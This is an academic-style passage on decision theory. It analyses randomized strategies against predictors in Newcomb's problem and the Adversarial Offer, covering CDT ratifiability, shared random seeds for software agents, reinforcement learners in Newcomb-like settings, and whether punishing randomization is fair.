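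A player who takes both boxes with probability *q* averages $1,000 × *q* more than one who always takes only the opaque box. Omega fills that box only if *q* is below one half, so the gain is always below $500. Randomizing would still help if Omega reversed 1% of its forecasts at random. The two-toss player would then average $990,250, compared with $990,000 for always taking one box and $11,000 for always taking both.

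The agent has to follow the result of its coin. Neal gives the example of an agent that has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 and faces a predictor who can see this. The agent can deduce that the predictor forecast one box, so the million must be there. Both EDT and CDT would now have the agent take both boxes, however the coin lands. But a predictor who knew that the agent would ignore its coin would have forecast two boxes and left the opaque box empty.

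*Cheating Omega* acknowledges that a seeded generator would not be good enough. Suppose Omega successfully replays the draw with probability *r* and otherwise knows only the probabilities. If the player takes both boxes with probability *q*, randomizing changes the player's average by *q* × (1,000 − 1,000,000*r*) dollars, so the gain disappears when *r* reaches one in a thousand. If the replay always works, the two-toss player averages $750,250, because the opaque box is empty whenever the tosses tell the player to take both.

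The scheme also violates the puzzle's assumption that Omega predicts reliably. If a player takes both boxes 49% of the time, Omega's forecast of one box is right only 51% of the time. The puzzle therefore needs a rule for players who randomize.

### Nozick's rule and Aaronson's rule

In the first endnote of his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomize. An EDT agent then takes only the opaque box with certainty, because randomizing would be evidence that the box is empty. A CDT agent still takes both boxes with certainty.

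In a reply to *Cheating Omega*, one reader suggested that Omega fill the box only for players who take one box with probability 1. Another objected that nobody can reach that probability, since a player might die before choosing, and the first reader lowered the requirement to more than 99.95%. At that threshold, a player could take both boxes a little less than once in 2,000 games and gain just under 50 cents per game on average.

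Scott Aaronson's rule, which Neal reports, has no threshold. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box with probability *p*, it puts the million in the opaque box with probability *p*. The agent's average is then

1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 + 999,000*p*.

Each percentage point of probability given to two-boxing lowers the expected payoff by $9,990, so EDT recommends *p* = 1. CDT holds the contents of the box fixed and recommends *p* = 0. The two theories therefore disagree as they do in the original problem, without any rule against randomizing. Neal notes a drawback, which is that the predictor's accuracy can fall to one half.

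| Predictor's rule | Agent always takes one box | Agent takes both one time in four | Agent always takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the box if one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box only for certain one-boxers (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box with probability *p* (Aaronson) | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $1,000 |
| Replays the draw | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $1,000 |

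In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that follows Aaronson's rule and knows only the agent's probabilities gives the same average payoff as one that replays the agent's draw perfectly. The million is worth the same to the agent whether or not it also takes the $1,000, so its average depends on how often the box is full and how often it takes both boxes, not on whether the two happen together. But in the Adversarial Offer, the $3 in a box is worth nothing to a buyer who takes the other box, so the buyer's average depends heavily on whether the seller's choice follows the buyer's draw.

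### Four sellers who know the buyer's probabilities

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller charges $1 for either of two boxes and puts $3 in each box that she expects the buyer not to take. The original story does not specify what she does when the buyer randomizes. If she knows the buyer's exact probabilities but cannot foresee the draw, she might follow any of these four rules.

A proportional seller fills each box with probability 1 − *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the chance that the buyer takes box *i*. A buyer who splits evenly between the boxes finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. The buyer does better by sometimes declining to buy. If it takes each box with probability *p*, its average gain is 2*p*(2 − 3*p*), which is largest when *p* is one third. Each box is then full two thirds of the time. The buyer makes a purchase two thirds of the time and gains $1 on average when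 it does, or about $0.67 overall.

Suppose a seller puts money in every box that the buyer takes with probability below one half. A buyer who takes each of two boxes with probability 49% and declines 2% of the time gains $2 whenever it buys, an average of $1.96 per offer. If it instead takes each box with probability exactly one half, both boxes are empty and it loses $1.

Suppose the seller, like Omega in *Cheating Omega*, predicts whichever of the three options is most likely. She fills every box except the one she predicted, or both boxes if she predicted declining. The buyer should therefore make declining slightly more likely than either box. With 34% on declining and 33% on each box, it finds both boxes full and gains $1.32 on average. By shrinking that margin, it can bring its average gain as close as it likes to $1.33.

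A punishing seller follows the original rule for buyers who don't randomize and leaves both boxes empty for those who do. Any mix that includes buying loses money, and so does always taking the same box. The buyer does best by declining, which yields $0.

| Seller's rule | Half on each box | 33% on each box, 34% declining | 49% on each box, 2% declining | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
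| Proportional | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.52 | $0.67 |
| Under half | −$1.00 | $1.32 | $1.96 | just under $2 |
| All but the likeliest | $0.50 | $1.32 | $0.49 | just under $1.33 |
| Punishes randomizing | −$1.00 | −$0.66 | −$0.98 | $0 |

The bottom row also shows what the buyer would earn from a seller who could replay every draw, because in both cases the box it takes is always empty. Hiding the seed would protect the buyer from the replaying seller but not from the punishing one.

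An EDT or FDT buyer that can commit to a mix picks the one with the best average payoff. Against the under-half and likeliest-choice sellers, no mix is best, because the buyer can always do better by moving a little closer to the threshold. In practice it should keep some distance from the threshold, because its payoff would collapse if it went slightly too far, as the leader's did in the commitment games.

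### Why CDT can be left without a stable choice

An even split between the boxes is ratifiable against the proportional seller. A buyer that knows it will split evenly expects to gain 50 cents from either box and nothing from declining, so it has no reason to change its mind. Choosing each box or declining with probability one third is more profitable but not ratifiable, because a buyer that knew it was following this mix would expect to gain $1 from either box, so under CDT it would never decline.

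Against the under-half seller, no choice of probabilities is ratifiable for the buyer. If the buyer gives each box a probability below one half, both boxes are full, so under CDT it should stop declining. If it gives only one box a probability below one half, that box is full and the other is empty, so the buyer would rather switch to the full one. If it gives each box exactly one half, both are empty and the buyer would rather decline.

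Much the same happens with the seller who forecasts the buyer's most likely choice. Whichever box she forecasts is empty while the other is full, and if she forecasts declining, both are full. An even split between the boxes could still be ratifiable if she broke ties with a fair coin toss, because each box would then be full half the time, but not if she broke them alphabetically. The punishing seller also leaves CDT with no ratifiable choice, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observed.

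Unlike the proportional rule, these three rules all contain a jump, a point at which a tiny change in the buyer's probabilities completely changes a box's contents. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that a ratifiable policy always exists when outcomes depend continuously on the agent's probabilities, and notes that one may not exist otherwise. Even when a ratifiable policy exists, it may not be the best one, as the difference between $0.50 and $0.67 shows.

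### What running a copy reveals

A seller rarely reads exact probabilities out of a program. Bell and colleagues point out that finding them exactly may be infeasible even with the source code, but that anyone who can run the agent can estimate them by sampling. What the seller learns depends on how many copies she runs and where they get their random numbers.

Suppose she runs one copy with a separate random draw and puts $3 in each box that the copy doesn't take. The copy takes box *i* with probability *p*(*i*), so the box is full with probability 1 − *p*(*i*). This makes her a proportional seller without her having to calculate any probabilities.

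If she runs many copies with separate draws, she can estimate the probabilities and apply one of the other rules, but with some error. Suppose an under-half seller runs 100 copies of a buyer that gives each box a 49% probability. Her estimate for a given box is half or more about 46% of the time, and she then leaves that box empty. The buyer's average falls from $1.96 to about 60 cents. If the buyer lowers each probability to 40%, its average rises again to about $1.50. Because of sampling error, the chance that she leaves a box empty rises gradually as the box's probability approaches one half, so the buyer no longer does best by staying just under one half.

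With the buyer's own seed and inputs, one copy is enough to reveal the draw, and further copies add nothing.

Detecting a lopsided mix takes many separate runs. A buyer that declines 90% of the time and otherwise buys has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of declining in all of ten runs, in which case the seller will think it always declines. The seller needs 29 runs to reduce this chance below 5%. If the buyer buys only 1% of the time, the chance of ten declines in a row is about 90%, and the seller needs about 300 runs to reduce it below 5%.

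This doesn't make it profitable to randomize a little against Nozick's predictor. Suppose the predictor runs ten copies of the agent and fills the opaque box only if all ten take one box. An agent that takes both boxes 1% of the time gains an average of $10 from the transparent box. But in 9.6% of cases at least one copy takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, which costs the agent $96,000 on average.

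Neal considers a more forgiving predictor, who simulates a person's thoughts three times, imperfectly, and forecasts whatever at least two of the simulations do. Suppose the person and the simulations all take one box with probability *p*, each with a separate draw. The best *p* is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. The extra $1,000 is then worth about 17 cents on average. The chance that two or more simulations take both boxes is about one in 12 million, which reduces the average winnings by about half that amount and leaves a net gain of about 8 cents.

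The gain grows with the number of simulations because the majority more reliably matches the agent's likelier action. By the same calculation, an agent that takes both boxes 30% of the time would gain about $287 against a predictor who goes by the majority of 101 runs. The limit on such gains is again $500.

Neal also shows that the person would choose this mix even without committing to it in advance. None of the four participants, one real and three simulated, can tell which it is. With probability 1/4, the one deliberating is real, and taking one box forfeits $1,000. With probability 3/4, it is a simulation, and its choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In that case, taking one box gains the real person $1 million. The expected loss and gain are equal at the same *p* of 0.99983, and EDT and CDT agree on it.

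Neal takes this result to refute the idea that the person and the simulations are really one agent who must make one choice. For a program, whether the refutation holds depends on the random seed. If the agent and its three copies share a seed, they all make the same draw, so on the one occasion in 6,000 when the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is always empty. The mixed strategy that gained 8 cents now loses about $166 on average. Neal grants that a predictor could duplicate an AI participant exactly, but he treats this as a different problem from the one about humans.

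### Separate draws and shared draws in the Adversarial Offer

The same contrast can determine whether an agent should buy at all. An appendix to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a seller who runs four copies of the buyer and punishes randomizing. If the copies don't all do the same thing, she concludes that the buyer randomizes, and she leaves both boxes empty. If all four take the same box, she puts $3 in the other one. If all four decline, she puts $3 in one of the boxes at random.

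When the buyer and the copies all draw separately, the buyer should decline most of the time and occasionally buy. Let *p* be its total chance of buying. The copies all decline with probability (1 − *p*)⁴, and a box that the buyer then takes is worth $1.50 on average. For small *p*, its average gain is therefore very close to

*p* × (1.5(1 − *p*)⁴ − 1).

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 9.6%, and Cooper and colleagues find that it is largest when *p* is about 4.6%. The buyer then gains roughly 1.1 cents per offer.

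If the buyer and all four copies share a seed, buying with any positive probability loses money on average, because whenever the buyer takes a box, the copies have taken the same one and the seller has left it empty. The buyer should therefore always decline. Buying 4.6% of the time, for example, would cost it 4.6 cents on average.

In an intermediate case, the copies share a seed with one another, but the buyer adds a fresh physical bit that they lack. The four copies always agree, so the seller never notices any randomizing. A buyer that chooses between the boxes with a fair toss gains 50 cents on average. To detect the randomizing, the seller has to run more than one copy and give them different random inputs.

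Cooper and colleagues use such examples to examine a defence of CDT that resembles Neal's. They ask whether a CDT agent could arrive at the best advance plan in every problem of this kind if it thought it might be a simulation inside the predictor. This can work with the proportional seller. Suppose she runs one copy of the buyer, and the buyer thinks it is equally likely to be the real buyer or the copy. It compares taking B1 with declining, assuming that the other one takes each option a third of the time. If it is the real buyer, B1 is worth $1 after the price. If it is the copy, taking B1 removes $3 from a box that the real buyer will take a third of the time, an average loss of $1. The gain and the loss cancel, so CDT no longer objects to declining a third of the time, and the buyer can follow the plan that earns $0.67.

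They prove more generally that if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, there is always a way to assign such beliefs so that CDT endorses the best advance plan, although it may endorse worse plans too. The proof assumes that the agent and everyone who depends on its policy draw their actions separately, and they report that this assumption cannot be relaxed. This seriously limits the result for software, where a shared seed is easy to arrange and may be the default.

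The method also fails for some rules where the predictor's response jumps at a certain probability. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any probability above zero. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0. The best plan is never to drink. But an agent certain that it won't drink infers that the wine is safe, so under CDT it should drink. They show that no reasonable theory of which copy the agent might be can fix this.

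The jump disappears if the demon has to rely on one run of a copy that makes its own random draw. An agent that drinks with probability *p* then averages *p* − 101*p*², which is positive for small *p* and largest when it drinks about once in 202 times. The gain is only 0.0025, but CDT can now follow the agent's best plan.

### Agents that learn from their rewards

The agents discussed so far reason about the predictor, but many programs learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Bell and colleagues study a common type that estimates the average reward from each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate.

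Their first example is a self-driving car whose operator lets it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days turn out better. But once many cars always drive carefully and people know it, other drivers start cutting them off. The test missed this because it measured the effect of a single day's choice, while drivers respond to the policy.

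Bell and colleagues give their learners a version of Newcomb's problem that follows Aaronson's rule. The opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of taking only that box, and the other box holds 5. They consider this version more realistic for AI than the usual one, since a program can act pseudorandomly while its source code reveals its probabilities. An agent that takes only the opaque box 80% of the time averages 8 when it does so and 13 when it takes both. Taking both yields 5 more at any probability, so the agent learns to take both more often. It ends up with 5 a round, although an agent that always took only the opaque box would get 10.

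Their main theorem explains this by showing that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. The learner therefore behaves like a ratificationist without having any theory of causation. The result depends on continued exploration. An agent that stops trying both boxes early enough could keep taking only one, because it would never find out that taking both pays more.

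A learner can reach the opposite answer if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. One-boxing then has the higher average reward, whatever the agent's probabilities. This may explain the results of an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016). Unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility, which most accounts of the problem identify with one-boxing.

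In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the option that currently looks best cannot keep to this mix, so it keeps switching between the cities. An agent that draws its action with the softmax formula can do better if the temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, escaping is worth 10 and meeting him in Damascus is worth nothing. With slow cooling, the agent reliably learned to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is both ratifiable and optimal.

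Even the softmax agent seems to fail in a form of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw. But while the agent mostly plays rock, paper earns more, so it moves to paper, and then scissors looks better. In Bell and colleagues' runs, the agents kept shifting between moves. They conjecture that the agents never settle, but have not proved it. They have proved that softmax agents cannot settle in a specially built problem with three actions.

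*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a different kind of learner, which considers many hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects to earn, the learner must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. The learner must also not expect more than it earns on average.

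They apply this to a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 otherwise, so it pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. An agent that always knew its own choice and chose the better option would contradict itself. The learner avoids this. The hypothesis "take the sure option and get 1/2" is correct whenever the learner follows it, so the learner can reject it only finitely many times. The learner must therefore come to expect at least 1/2 and earn it on average, which it can do only by taking the sure option almost every time, and it learns to do this without randomizing.

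An unpredictable coin would still help the agent here. If the program's run and the agent's choice used separate draws, an agent that took the risky option a quarter of the time would average 0.5625. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that their learners come to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payoff if they lack the computing power to predict it. For example, a learner offered bets on ever more remote binary digits of pi comes to accept a bet when the sure alternative pays less than 1/2 and refuse it when the alternative pays more.

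An agent can also evaluate whole policies, which lets it notice when changing its probabilities changes the world's response. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes such an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers a set of possible environments and judges each policy by the lowest average payoff it would get in any of them. This resembles Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion that a causal agent judge each box by its least favourable set of probabilities.

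### Is it fair to punish randomizing?

If a decision theory does badly against Nozick's predictor or the punishing seller, its defenders can argue that the test is at fault. Neal objects that the restriction in Nozick's endnote is unmotivated. He writes that everyone would find it odd if the predictor withheld the million from anyone whose deliberations involved logarithms, and he thinks it equally odd to penalize randomizing, which people commonly do in games. But he doesn't think the restriction matters much in the standard problem.

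Critics in the online discussion of the Adversarial Offer made a similar complaint. One held that a predictor should be allowed only to forecast what the agent does or to sample its output a finite number of times. He compared forecasting that "the agent will randomize" to forecasting that the agent will follow a certain decision theory, and argued that anyone can make any theory look bad by punishing its followers. Another compared the punishing seller to an examiner who deducts marks for crossings-out. A sensible student would work out the answer on scrap paper and copy it out neatly. The examiner would then be judging the whole exam paper, and the student would still need some method for deciding what to write on it.

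The same critic argued that the problem is either trivial or incoherent. If the predictor can foresee the random numbers, it can forecast the action, and the randomizing is irrelevant. If it cannot, no seller can be right 99% of the time against a buyer who tosses a fair coin. The point about accuracy is correct and explains why the offer needs a rule for buyers who randomize, but it doesn't show which rule is right. The critic accepted the under-half and proportional rules, since both depend on the chance that the buyer will take a particular box, and objected only to rules that depend on the buyer's method of choosing.

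Oesterheld replied that the probabilities are part of the agent's behaviour. An agent that can randomize chooses a distribution over actions, just as one that cannot chooses a single action. He agreed that it would be unfair to punish an agent for multiplying numbers in a certain way or for feeling wistful. He would also excuse an agent that used a random number only to decide which option to evaluate first, if the order did not affect what it did. But he saw no reason to forbid a predictor from reacting to the distribution. He added that EDT and CDT can rank distributions as easily as single actions, and that only ratificationism breaks down when the predictor's reaction changes discontinuously with the probabilities, which he regards as a mark against ratificationism.

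Oesterheld also accepted part of the critics' case. If a payoff depends only on the agent's action and a finite number of samples from its distribution, a ratifiable option exists, by the same theorem that Bell and colleagues use. This may not hold for agents that regard some outcomes as worse than any amount of ordinary loss, because a predictor could draw two samples and impose such an outcome whenever they differ, which brings the jump back.

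Oesterheld has the stronger argument about probabilities. Drivers who cut off a cautious car, or an investor who refuses a robot that defects too often, react to how an agent tends to act, and nobody would call that a trick. The critics are right about a seller who punishes the mere use of a random number. The difference is clear in software. A seller who runs copies with different random inputs and compares their actions will notice randomizing only if it changes the action, but a seller who reads the log of calls to the random number generator will also punish a program that requests a number and ignores it.

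The sudden drop from full boxes to empty ones is harder to justify than the penalty itself. The buyer that buys 4.6% of the time makes its 1.1 cents because running four copies often fails to show that it randomizes. With more copies, the seller would detect this more often, and the buyer's best probability of buying would shrink towards zero. Nozick's rule is the limiting case, in which the predictor can run unlimited copies.

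A seller can know that a buyer will randomize without watching the buyer do it. Oesterheld pointed out in the discussion that an agent may always have access to noise from radioactive decay, but whether it uses the noise is still a deterministic step in its program. The seller can predict that step from an old copy of the buyer, before the noise exists.
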